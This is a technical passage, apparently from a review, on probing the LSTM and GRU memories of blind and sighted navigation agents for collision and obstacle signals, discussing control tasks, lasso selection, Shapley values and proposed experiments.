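The neurons a search turns up depend on the comparison cases. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of searching a language model for neurons that respond to politicians. If the comparison cases are random words, the search may turn up a neuron that responds to any person. If they are only names of people, it may turn up one that responds to anything political. For a collision neuron, free forward moves are harder comparison cases than turns. Free forward moves right beside a wall would be harder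 still, because they would also expose a unit that tracks being near an obstacle.

Pham and colleagues tested whether the outputs of their sighted agents predicted that the next move would end in a collision. Some cases are easy to predict because an agent that is already stuck will probably collide again. When the researchers kept only decisions at positions and headings where the agent had not been stuck before, the AUC of these outputs fell to between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Depth images still reached 0.71 to 0.85. These figures don't apply directly to the blind agent, because its units register past contact rather than predict future contact, but long runs of pushing at the same wall could also raise the score of a probe on that agent.

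### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it learns well, not because the memory represents the answer clearly. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Working with language, they give each word in the vocabulary a random grammatical label, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels, a control task it can do only by memorising words. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity in this sense is a property of a probe, whereas elsewhere in the study of neurons it is a property of a single unit.

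Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control task this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating a small difference as a sign that nobody can tell what the probe has used. Hewitt and Liang found larger differences for linear probes than for multilayer probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech labels. This is mildly reassuring about the blind-agent study, which used a linear probe. The reduced probe has only ten weights and a constant, so it can memorise very little.

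Translating the control task directly to navigation would be less informative than it sounds. The agent turns in steps of 10 degrees, so it has 36 possible headings, and three of its actions leave the episode running, which gives 108 combinations of heading and action that could each get a random label. But the memory contains the heading and the action, because both are inputs, so a probe might read off some of the labels without memorising them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this kind of problem in language models. A probe that looked the most selective by other measures scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation holds no information about random labels.

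A newer variant fits the collision case better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffle the real labels among states at the same position and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. This second probe can learn only the effect of position. For all 50 probes in the main analysis, the probe trained on real labels scored higher than its shuffled counterpart, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

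This can be turned into a test for contact by using the last action instead of position. Researchers would shuffle the collision labels among the forward moves and leave the labels on turns unchanged. In the example of 1,000 steps, a probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only that collisions follow forward moves, which gives an AUC of about 0.735. Any higher AUC from the probe trained on the real labels would have to come from contact or something correlated with it.

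### Why these ten and not others

The ten units may jointly detect contact without being the ten that matter most. Zou and Hastie explain that when several inputs are highly correlated, the lasso's L1 penalty tends to keep only one of them, chosen arbitrarily.

If two units have identical activity and the best prediction requires a combined weight of 2, the probe can put all of it on the first unit, split it equally, or split it 0.5 to 1.5. The prediction and the L1 penalty, $2\lambda$, are the same in each case. Suppose a third, unrelated unit has a weight of 1.5. If the first unit has the full weight of 2, it ranks first and the second, with a weight of zero, drops out. If the first two units have a weight of 1 each, the third ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on how the weight is split, which the loss function does not determine. A squared penalty would favor the equal split,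 because the penalties for the three splits would be $4\lambda$, $2\lambda$ and $2.5\lambda$.

Real units are rarely exact copies of each other, but when two are nearly identical, a little noise in the sample can determine which one is kept. The blind agent's memory contains near-copies by design, because every cell with an open output gate appears in both $h$ and $c$.

Zou and Hastie's own remedy, the elastic net, adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty so that correlated inputs are kept or dropped together. *Random lasso* (2011) points out that the elastic net also pushes the weights of correlated inputs towards each other, even when the right weights have opposite signs. This could easily happen in a collision probe. A unit that marks "position unchanged" and one that marks "last action was a turn" would usually be active together, and the probe would have to subtract the second from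 the first to find blocked moves. *Random lasso* instead repeats the selection on many resampled versions of the data and pools the results. Applying this method to the blind agent would show whether the same ten units are selected repeatedly.

The size of a weight is also an uncertain guide to a unit's importance. Zou and Hastie's formula reduced weights of 3 and 1.2 to 2 and 0.2, so the larger went from 2.5 times the smaller to ten times. *Structured Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Receptive Fields in Salamander Retinal Ganglion Cells* (2026) warns against this distortion in work on real neurons, where the size of a weight is supposed to represent the strength of a response. Selecting the ten units required only the order of the weights, which stays the same if the units are uncorrelated but may change if they are correlated.

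Statisticians have known about these weaknesses for two decades, but *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that researchers who search for neurons in language models have not systematically examined their consequences. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish machine-written text from human text, selecting them once with an L1 penalty and once by each neuron's individual AUC. The overlap between the two sets (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set) was only 0.05 to 0.19.

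That figure is low partly because the sets differ in size. For four of the text generators, the L1 sets had 58 to 74 neurons and the other sets had 238 to 784. A set of 60 that lay entirely inside a set of 600 would have an overlap of only 0.1. The study's reason for preferring the L1 sets is that they are smaller and easier to interpret. Silencing them lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.52 to 6.90 for the larger sets. That result could equally well mean that the L1 sets leave out most of the neurons that carry the same information, so silencing them changes little.

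The most obvious gap in the blind-agent study is the lack of a comparison with randomly drawn units. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) makes that comparison for neurons selected to predict factual errors in language models. On one set of trivia questions, the selected neurons did better than random neurons from the same layers at every set size. In other tests the advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons in one model and 128 in another, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. The paper therefore describes its selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" and not as the only carriers of the information. In the blind agents, ten units out of 3,072 is a very small set, so ten random ones would probably do much worse than the selected ten. But a few hundred random ones might match them, which would mean that the information is spread through the memory and the ten are a convenient place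 to read it.

A good score can also reflect the quality of the probe more than that of the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this by pairing rankings with probes they did not come from. They ranked the 768 neurons in each of three layers of a multilingual language model for properties such as tense and gender, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe, much as the blind-agent study did. Another used a probe that models each neuron's values as a bell curve, and a third used the difference between a neuron's average values under different labels. They also used random and reversed rankings for comparison.

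In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, as expected. In the rest, one probe given random or even reversed rankings could outperform the other probe given its own best ranking, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have credited the wrong neurons. This happened partly because the bell-curve probe memorised individual words, which a ten-weight linear probe on a million samples can hardly do.

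With small sets, which are more relevant to the blind agent, the linear probe did better with the bell-curve ranking than with its own. This suggests that ranking by linear weights is weakest for sets as small as the one Wijmans and colleagues chose with it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports results somewhat more favorable to linear weights. It compared L1 weights with differences in means, a simpler method, when the concepts of interest were correlated, as collisions and forward moves are. L1 weights chose better neurons for very small sets, but differences in means generally became the better method somewhere between five and ten neurons, which is close to the blind agent's set of ten.

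Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probes can miss important neurons that duplicate those already chosen, and recommend pruning repeatedly to find them all. For the blind agent, this would mean deleting the ten dimensions and refitting the probe on the other 3,062. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the ten would be one sufficient set among many. If accuracy fell sharply, the ten would be much harder to replace.

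### One unit at a time

Wijmans and colleagues evaluated the ten units only as a group. Testing each unit individually would have been easy, and researchers had already done this on a similar network with a similar selection method. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others.

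They then tested that unit by itself. A single threshold on its value classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. A plot of its values had two humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. The unit held nearly all the sentiment information that a linear probe could extract, which justifies calling it a sentiment unit. The blind-agent study has no equivalent figure for any of its ten units.

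Gurnee and colleagues made the single-unit test part of a general method, sparse probing, in which a probe may use at most $k$ neurons. Finding the best set gets hard as $k$ grows. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose ten units from 3,072, so researchers use shortcuts such as L1 ranking. For $k = 1$, a computer can try all 3,072 units. Gurnee and colleagues also refit the probe after choosing the neurons, which removes the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. Wijmans and colleagues do not say whether they did this for their ten units.

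For each candidate, Gurnee and colleagues report precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Low precision with high recall suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower. Even high scores can mislead if the sample contains too few easily confused cases. One neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95, but in a raw count, titles accounted for less than half of its activations and the rest were section headings.

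For the blind agent, the score of the best single unit and the activity of the units after each collision would help to tell several possibilities apart:

| What the ten units might be | Best single unit | Activity after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One collision unit with minor helpers | Nearly as good as all ten | The same unit each time |
| Copies of one collision signal | Nearly as good as all ten | All the copies together |
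| Collision units for different headings | Misses most collisions | Only the units for the current heading |
| Shared codes, like units A and B | Raises many false alarms | Several units, each also active after other events |

Only the second row would fit the plural "collision-detection neurons" in its ordinary sense. In the first row there would be one collision neuron, in the third a group of narrower detectors, and in the fourth a code that can be interpreted only as a whole.

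### Why a single LSTM unit can be meaningful

An LSTM's gates give a reason to expect meaningful single units, because they act on each number separately. If a network reads a list of numbers only through weighted sums, one can rotate the whole list, mixing every number with every other, and adjust the weights to compensate. The network then behaves identically, though each number now means something else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the vectors that represent words in language models as an example, and argues that it makes little sense to interpret their individual numbers. When a network does something to each number separately, the individual axes have a role that a rotation would destroy, and the paper calls this a privileged basis.

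An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately. Suppose the agent is storing a contact and a distance, each with value 1, and needs to forget the contact. If each has its own cell, the cell state is (1, 1), and forget gates of 0 and 1 turn it into (0, 1). Suppose instead that the first cell holds the sum of the two values and the second holds the contact minus the distance, so that the state is (2, 0). Forgetting the contact now requires changing the state to (1, −1). A forget gate can only multiply a cell by a number between 0 and 1, so the second cell stays at 0. The network would have to compute a correction and write it in as new content. Keeping things that expire at different times in different cells is simpler, and a record of the last step's contact expires much sooner than a record of where the agent has been.

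Written out over all earlier steps, and starting from an empty memory, the cell state is

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\big(i_j \odot f_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot f_t\big)\odot g_j$$

so each cell holds its own weighted sum of past content, with its own schedule for forgetting. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, found that this gating does most of the work. When they removed the simple recurrent network embedded in the LSTM and left the gates, performance was as good in most of their tests. *RotLSTM* (2021) shows the limits of the standard design from the other side. It adds a mechanism that rotates pairs of cells into each other, which the ordinary update cannot do directly. On most of a set of simple question-answering tasks, the modified network needed less training to reach similar or higher accuracy, and on two of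 them its accuracy rose by about 20%.

This is a reason to look at single units, but it doesn't guarantee finding anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that features often fail to line up with the axes even when the basis is privileged. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) observes that most units in recurrent networks have no clear interpretation, so it analyses the hidden state as a whole. A network can still contain an interpretable unit when most of its units have no clear interpretation. Radford and colleagues found one sentiment unit among 4,096, though the others presumably had some function too.

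### Several features in one unit

Units are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Some units must then respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found what they believe was the first example in the neurons of a full language model. Three neurons in one layer each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. None was a reliable detector alone, but the sum of their values separated "social security" almost perfectly from other combinations of the same words.

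Superposition works best for features that never occur together, because the network never has to represent two of them at once. The possible outcomes of a step are such features, since the agent has either collided, moved freely, turned left or turned right. Units A and B in the earlier table represent these four outcomes with two numbers. However, experiments with small artificial networks suggest that the most frequent and important features tend to get their own dimensions, and contact must be both frequent and useful for an agent that feels its way along walls. Theory therefore does not settle whether the blind agent learned to represent collision in superposition or in its own dimension.

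A memory of 3,072 numbers may not have spare capacity either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a recurrent network has to keep track of how old each item is as well as what it is. To recall $d$ features from the current step and from each of the last $\tau$ steps, it must keep $d(\tau+1)$ items available. Five features from the current step and each of the last 1,000 steps would make 5,005 items. A trained network can drop some of them, as the blind agent does with its excursions, but it may still have to store many in overlapping form. The contact signal for the latest step would then share units with traces of much older events.

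Recent work on language models is more encouraging about small groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. They also found that such computations can be described as compactly with neurons as with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activity down into simpler parts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) surveys related cases, including small sets of neurons that carry out rules of thumb for arithmetic. These models are transformers, not LSTMs, and the explanations usually involve groups of neurons rather than single ones, but the findings make it less surprising that ten units could carry most of a signal.

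A further test could show whether the blind agent's individual units have a special role. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied a layer's activity by a random matrix, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the neurons. They then searched for the best single axes the same way they had searched for the best single neurons. The real neurons predicted two-word phrases better than the random mixtures did. The same test on the blind agent would mix all 3,072 dimensions at random and repeat the L1 selection. A signal concentrated in a few units would spread over all the new axes, and ten of those would recover very little of it. If ten mixed axes also reached 96%, the original units would be no better for detecting collisions than any other set of directions in the memory.

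## Agents that can see: obstacles ahead, but little trace of contact

A year before the blind-agent study, Dwivedi and colleagues looked for signals of collisions and of obstacles ahead in agents with cameras. The memory of their better ObjectGoal agent showed whether the way ahead was clear, but none of their agents' memories held a good record of collisions.

### The iSEE experiment

The researchers' method, the Interpretability System for Embodied Agents (iSEE), uses the AI2-THOR simulator. They trained two agents for ObjectGoal and two for PointGoal. One agent in each pair processed its camera images with ResNet18, a standard image network, while the other used a small five-layer network trained together with the rest of the agent.

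The image features and an encoding of the goal feed into a GRU with 512 units, and a linear layer turns the units' values into action probabilities. Those 512 values are the agent's whole memory, so it has no separate cell state that could hold a collision signal the probes missed.

Performance levelled off after about 50 million steps, so the researchers studied the agents as they stood just past that point:

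| Agent | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectGoal, ResNet18 | 45.8% | 23.0 |
| ObjectGoal, small network | 12.4% | 5.6 |
| PointGoal, ResNet18 | 92.5% | 75.5 |
| PointGoal, small network | 87.8% | 71.2 |

Each agent had an untrained counterpart with the same architecture. The untrained ResNet18 versions kept an image network pretrained to classify photographs, but their GRU weights were random. In the untrained small-network versions, all the weights were random.

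A person chose the agents' paths, steering through the rooms to explore them fully and bump into things on purpose. Capable agents seldom collide or revisit places, so their own paths would have given the probes few examples of either. The researchers fed the camera images from the person's paths to all eight networks and recorded their memories. The 59 training episodes averaged 480 steps and the 42 test episodes 470, which gave about 28,000 samples for training the probes and 20,000 for testing them.

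The probes were gradient-boosted trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, here up to ten in a row, then gives a prediction. Each test involves one unit, such as whether unit 10 is above 0.2. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike a linear probe, trees can pick up a fact that depends on interactions between units, for instance when unit 10 matters only if unit 20 is high.

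The researchers trained a separate probe for each fact. The facts included collisions, the target's distance and visibility, the agent's distance from its starting point, and whether it had visited its current location before. For obstacles, they checked 36 spots around the agent, in 12 directions and at three distances, and recorded whether the agent could stand at each one.

### What the trees could read from memory

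Of the ObjectGoal agents, only the one with ResNet18 had a memory that predicted free space well. For a spot two grid steps straight ahead, the correlation between prediction and truth was 0.45 and the AUC was 0.75. Accuracy fell as the direction turned away from the front, was lowest behind the agent, and rose again on the other side. This suggests the information comes mostly from what the camera can see.

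The untrained ResNet18 version did much worse than the trained one, although both had a ready-made image network, so the trained GRU must have learned to retain this information from the image. Predictions of free space, target visibility and visited places also improved as training went on.

The trees were worse at predicting collisions. In the ObjectGoal agents, they did little better with trained memories than with untrained ones, and in the PointGoal agents they had no success. The collision label most likely refers to the action just taken, because AI2-THOR reports whether an action succeeded together with the observation that follows it. If so, the trees were testing for a contact signal, as the blind agent's probe was.

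The PointGoal agents are the more surprising case because, like the blind agent, they could have inferred a blocked move from successive position readings. Besides the camera, they had a sensor that gave the target's distance and direction. If neither distance nor direction changes after an action, the agent has probably failed to move, though tilting the camera would also leave both unchanged.

Free space was easy to predict in every direction, both in the PointGoal agents and in the untrained networks. To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues replaced one input at a time. When they replaced the position sensor's input with noise, free space became easier to predict in front of the agent than behind it, as in ObjectGoal. When they left the sensor working and made the image black, free space became easier to predict behind the agent. They suggest that a change in the target's distance indicates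 that the agent has just moved, so the spot behind it must be free because the agent was just there.

If this is right, a network with random weights retains some trace of whether the agent moved on the last step, which is nearly the same as whether it collided. This fits the collision results, in which the untrained networks predicted collisions slightly better than the trained ones when only the position sensor was working. Dwivedi and colleagues infer that the trained agents may not need this information to reach their goal. The trained agents had also never encountered a black image in training, so their memory may have been disrupted. Still, the result makes it a more serious gap that the blind agent's collision test didn't include an untrained network.

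The untrained baselines gave inconsistent results. With the position sensor replaced by noise, the untrained PointGoal network with ResNet18 predicted free space as well as the trained one. The untrained ObjectGoal network did poorly, although it had the same kind of image network and also a random GRU. The study doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the goal inputs or from the particular random weights. Testing several random networks of each design would show how much the baselines vary.

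### Unit 402 and its Shapley value

To find out which units a probe relied on, the researchers used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds. In iSEE, the players are the memory units and the winnings are the trees' output.

The calculation starts with none of the units known, so the best guess is the probe's average output. It then reveals the units one at a time and notes how much the expected output changes when unit $i$ is revealed. This change depends on which units came before, so the method averages it over every possible order:

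$$\phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{M!}\Big[f_x(P_i^R \cup i) - f_x(P_i^R)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the probe, $x$ is the memory at one step, $M$ is the number of units, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all orders, and $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in order $R$. The term $f_x(S)$ is the expected output when only the units in $S$ are known.

Take a probe with two units, A and B, that estimates the chance that the way ahead is blocked:

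| Units known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If A comes first, it adds 0.30, and if it comes second, it adds 0.50. The same figures for B are 0.10 and 0.30. So

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 + 0.50) = 0.40, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20$$

The two values add up to 0.60, which equals the difference between the average output and the output for this step. With 512 units there are far too many orders to try, but a faster algorithm gives the exact values for trees. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the units by their mean absolute Shapley value over all test steps.

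Unit 402 was among the four units that mattered most for predicting free space straight ahead in the ObjectGoal agent with ResNet18. High values pushed the trees towards predicting "blocked", and low values towards "clear". In two example moments from an episode, the unit's value is negative with open floor ahead and positive with an obstacle ahead. The paper suggests that the unit "might be detecting obstacles ahead".

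Unit 402 is a candidate for an obstacle-ahead unit, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence for the blind agent's ten units as a group. Two moments are too few to establish a pattern, and a unit that responded to any large, plain surface near the camera could look the same in both. The study gives no figure for how well unit 402 predicts free space by itself or how often its activation is high when the way is clear. Its high rank also doesn't show that the agent uses it, which is why the researchers went on to silence groups of units.

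SHAP's rankings describe the probe and can be misleading about the network. In the PointGoal agent with the small image network, the top-ranked unit for predicting distance from the starting point, unit 311, hardly changed. Its variance over all the test episodes was $4.9 \times 10^{-9}$, or a standard deviation of about 0.00007. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that its changes may be too small to see, or that the trees combine it with another unit that tracks the target's distance.

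A unit with exactly the same value at every step would get a Shapley value of zero, because no threshold on its value could separate one step from another. The trees must therefore have been using the unit's tiny variations. This is easy for trees, since a threshold between 0.00010 and 0.00012 works as well as one between 1 and 2. Variation that small would make no difference to the agent's own final layer unless the unit had an enormous weight. The blind-agent study has the same limitation, because Wijmans and colleagues rescaled every dimension to the same spread, which hides which units vary too little to affect the agent's actions.

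### Why the results differ from the blind agent's

The simplest explanation is that an agent with a camera has less use for a record of contact. *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* provides some support. In it, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) ran a sighted PointGoal agent on a real robot. They measured how strongly each action depended on the depth image by calculating how much a small change in the image's features would alter the network's output.

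This dependence peaked when cardboard boxes fully blocked the way and the robot turned left and then right to find a way past. When the same boxes were in view but not blocking the route, the dependence was much lower, except at one step where the robot seemed to check whether they would get in the way. The agent evidently used its camera to deal with obstacles when it needed to. However, these are only a few episodes, and they show what influenced the robot's actions rather than what its memory contained.

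The blind-agent study offers a closer comparison, though for maps rather than collisions. Wijmans and colleagues took an agent with a depth camera and a position sensor, also in Habitat, and tried to decode floor plans from its memory. Training did not clearly help:

| Memory of the depth-camera agent | Overlap with the real map | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained | 42.9% | 53.1% |

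The two measures can disagree because a decoder can raise its overlap by marking too much of the map as free. Suppose 43 of 100 squares are free. A decoder that marks every square as free has an overlap of 43%, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A decoder that marks 45 squares, 25 of which are free, has a lower overlap (25 out of 63, or about 40%), but its map is clearly more informative, with a balanced accuracy of about 62%. The real figures look much like this pair, so the trained memory probably did contain more of the layout than the untrained one, but not much more.

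Wijmans and colleagues find no convincing evidence either way on whether sighted agents build maps. They conjecture that maps develop only when the task has no easier solution, and a camera may provide one by supplying details as the agent moves. A record of collisions might be unnecessary for the same reason. The map result comes from the same research team, simulator and decoding method as the blind-agent result, so most of the other differences between the blind-agent study and iSEE can't explain it.

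Vision explains less about iSEE's PointGoal agents because, Dwivedi and colleagues conclude, they rely less on images than the ObjectGoal agents do. They also had a position sensor that could reveal a blocked move. If they depended on that sensor much as the blind agent does, they should have at least some record of contact.

Another possible cause is the human driver. The blind agent's probe used memories from the agent's own journeys, while the iSEE networks processed the results of someone else's decisions for hundreds of steps. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose LSTM policies had to avoid other aircraft. When another controller took over briefly, typically for 10 or 20 steps, facts relevant to the task became harder to decode from the LSTM's hidden state,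 even though the drones had experienced such takeovers in training. The iSEE agents had no such preparation, and the person drove for the entire episode.

The human driver can't have ruined the agents' memories entirely, because the trees could still predict free space and target visibility from them. But both of those can be seen in the current image, whereas detecting a collision requires comparing it with the previous step, so collision prediction would suffer more if the memory were disturbed. Visited places are a better test because they also depend on the past. The trees predicted these better from the ResNet18 ObjectGoal agent's memory than from that of its untrained version, which suggests the trained agent's memory was still working to some extent. This isn't conclusive, because revisits become more common later in an episode, so a rough measure of elapsed time would help to predict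 them.

The networks also received different inputs. The blind agent receives its last action as input at every step. Dwivedi and colleagues describe only the image and the goal as inputs to their GRU, so on a human-driven path the network had to infer the person's last attempted action from the images. An unchanged image would reveal a blocked move, but only if the GRU had kept enough detail from the previous image to compare the two.

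Then there are the plain differences of scale and method:

| | Blind agent | iSEE agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | about 2 billion steps | about 50 million steps |
| Simulator | Habitat, whole buildings | AI2-THOR, rooms |
| Memory | LSTM, 3,072 numbers | GRU, 512 numbers |
| Probe | linear | boosted trees |
| Samples for the probe | 1 million | about 28,000 |

The number of samples is most likely to matter. A tree ten splits deep can have up to 1,024 endpoints, which leaves about 27 samples for each, and neighbouring samples from the same episode are very similar. A linear probe can combine a faint signal from hundreds of units at once, while a tree uses at most ten for any one prediction. Boosting compensates by combining many trees, but it needs plenty of data. If information about contact is spread thinly across the memory, a linear probe could find it where the trees fail. Dwivedi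 and colleagues don't report a linear probe on the same data, which would be quick to run.

An experiment that could separate vision from the choice of paths would train a blind agent and a sighted one that differ only in the camera, with the same network, simulator, inputs and number of steps. Researchers would then probe each agent's memory for collisions twice, once on its own journeys and once on human-driven ones. Two of the four results would be enough to tell the main explanations apart:

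| If the cause is | Sighted agent, own journeys | Blind agent, human-driven journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | weak signal | strong signal |
| Paths the agent did not choose | strong signal | weak signal |
| Both | weak signal | weak signal |
| Something else in the original studies | strong signal | strong signal |

The probe should be scored only on forward moves, so that the last action doesn't confound the result, and compared against several untrained networks. Part of this would take little extra work, because Wijmans and colleagues already had a trained depth-camera agent and had recorded its memory for the map decoder. They report no collision probe on that agent.

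### A robot in a real building

Later work decodes much more from sighted agents, but still not contact. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, ran 262 episodes with a physical robot that had learned PointGoal navigation in Habitat. The robot has a colour camera, four sensors that measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and two estimates of its own position. Its memory is a two-layer GRU with 1,024 units per layer. Three times a second, the policy picks one of 28 combinations of forward and turning speed. In the main real-world test, the robot reached the goal in 92.5% of episodes.

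The researchers trained a probe to map the 3 × 3 metres around the robot from the robot's memory. They trained it on simulated buildings, then applied it to memories from 14 episodes of the real robot. The maps matched the building well, even near doors and glass walls, and the largest errors were in the area the depth sensors couldn't cover. This obstacle-ahead signal is more detailed than the one iSEE found, because it gives the shape of the free space instead of a yes or no for each spot. But the study doesn't compare the map probe with an untrained network. iSEE showed that an untrained network can predict free space surprisingly well when it receives good sensor data.

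Another probe predicted where the robot would be over the next 20 steps, or about six seconds. In simulated buildings that the agent had not seen in training, a linear probe was off by 0.77 metres on average. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and the previous action. Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory contains a short-range plan and a model of how the robot moves. They compare this to a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next state and corrects the prediction with new sensor readings.

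An agent that predicts its own movement has most of what it needs to detect contact, because a collision makes the prediction badly wrong. The remaining step would be to test whether the size of the error can be read from the agent's memory, but the researchers report no such test. A positive result would mean something different here than in the blind agent, because this robot's training reward, unlike the blind agent's, subtracted 0.1 for every collision, ten times the penalty for an ordinary step.

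The robot may use its memory of having been blocked. When the researchers wiped its memory every 30, 10 or 3 seconds, its success rate fell from 100% to 85%, 80% and 75%, respectively. They think the robot forgot which areas it had already explored and got stuck. Each figure comes from at most 20 runs. Wiping the memory also removes everything in it, so the drop can't be attributed to forgotten obstacles alone.

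In one episode, people were standing in the doorway the robot had chosen. The network's value estimate, its forecast of future reward, fell as the robot looked for another way round and became negative when the robot could find no path through some glass panels. The estimate rose sharply when the robot gave up on that route. It seems to have responded to the way being blocked, but it is unclear whether that response came from vision, a lack of progress or contact.

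Janny and colleagues also used Shapley values to measure how much each of the robot's inputs contributed to its success rate and SPL. The position readings from the wheels and the depth scans mattered most, while the colour camera and the previous action mattered much less. This analysis avoids the problem with unit 311 because it measures effects on navigation instead of on a probe. The low value of the previous action doesn't support the idea that the robot relies on comparing what it tried to do with what happened. It doesn't rule this out either, since such comparisons might matter only in the rare moments when the robot is stuck.

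### Policy outputs and collision risk

If sighted agents do register obstacles, one might expect some sign of it in their choice of action. The test of outputs that Pham and colleagues ran on their six direction-following agents is part of VLN-SAFE, a benchmark from October 2026. With sliding switched off, they compared how well several signals predicted a collision within the next three actions, this time counting all decisions, including those where the agent was already stuck:

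| Signal | AUC across agents |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the agent's choice (entropy) | 0.412–0.673 |
| Gap between its two best options | 0.414–0.637 |
| Probability of stopping | 0.301–0.524 |
| Clearance measured from depth images | 0.759–0.832 |
| Record of earlier blocked moves | 0.862–0.981 |

An AUC well below 0.5 is still informative, because the signal can be reversed. The lowest AUC, 0.301, becomes 0.699 when reversed. This inverse relationship probably arises because an agent about to stop is not about to push forward. But the direction of the relationship varied from agent to agent, and every agent's best output was less informative than the depth images or the record of blocked moves.

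These tests examine the agents' outputs, and Pham and colleagues say that the hidden representations might still encode collision risk. A few summary numbers can easily omit information that the memory contains. An agent that assigns 90% probability to going forward and one that assigns 90% to turning away from a wall can have exactly the same uncertainty, though only the first is about to risk a collision. Selection also affects the results, because an agent that detects an obstacle and avoids it has no collision. The remaining collisions are disproportionately those in which the agent failed to detect the obstacle or to act on what it had detected. A probe on the hidden state at the same decisions would show which of these two failures occurred.

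The benchmark is evidence against the strongest version of the idea that vision makes contact unimportant. With sliding on, 38.5% to 56.8% of the agents' successful episodes included at least one collision. With sliding off, their success rates dropped by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, as many of them got stuck against things they could see. Some edges of the walkable area also have no visible surface, so they don't appear in depth images, and an agent can detect them only when its move is blocked.

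Pham and colleagues' add-on shows how the two signals complement each other. They tested its parts separately on one agent, with sliding off:

| Add-on | Success rate | Success without any collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Record of blocked moves only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth check only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |

The record of blocked moves, a contact signal, got the agent unstuck but did not prevent the first bump. The depth check, an obstacle-ahead signal, prevented many first bumps but did little for an agent that was already stuck. So even an agent with working depth cameras benefited from remembering where it had hit something, at least in a simulator where collisions stop it completely. Collisions also stop agents completely in AI2-THOR, which makes it harder to explain the lack of a clear contact signal in iSEE by vision alone.

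## What happens when units are removed or changed

The weights a probe uses to read a network's memory need not resemble the ones the policy uses. The difference is easy to see in iSEE's agents because a single linear layer turns their 512 memory values into a score for each action. If $h$ is the memory and $W$ and $b$ are that layer's weights and biases, the scores are $Wh + b$, so changing the memory by $\delta$ changes the scores by exactly $W\delta$.

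Suppose a memory has only two units, and the score for moving forward minus the score for turning is $2h_1 + 0h_2$. If $h_2$ is 1 after every collision and 0 otherwise, a probe can use it to identify collisions perfectly, but changing $h_2$ would not affect the next action. The unit might still affect later actions, since the GRU feeds its whole memory into the next update. Testing this requires changing the unit and observing what the agent does.

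### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

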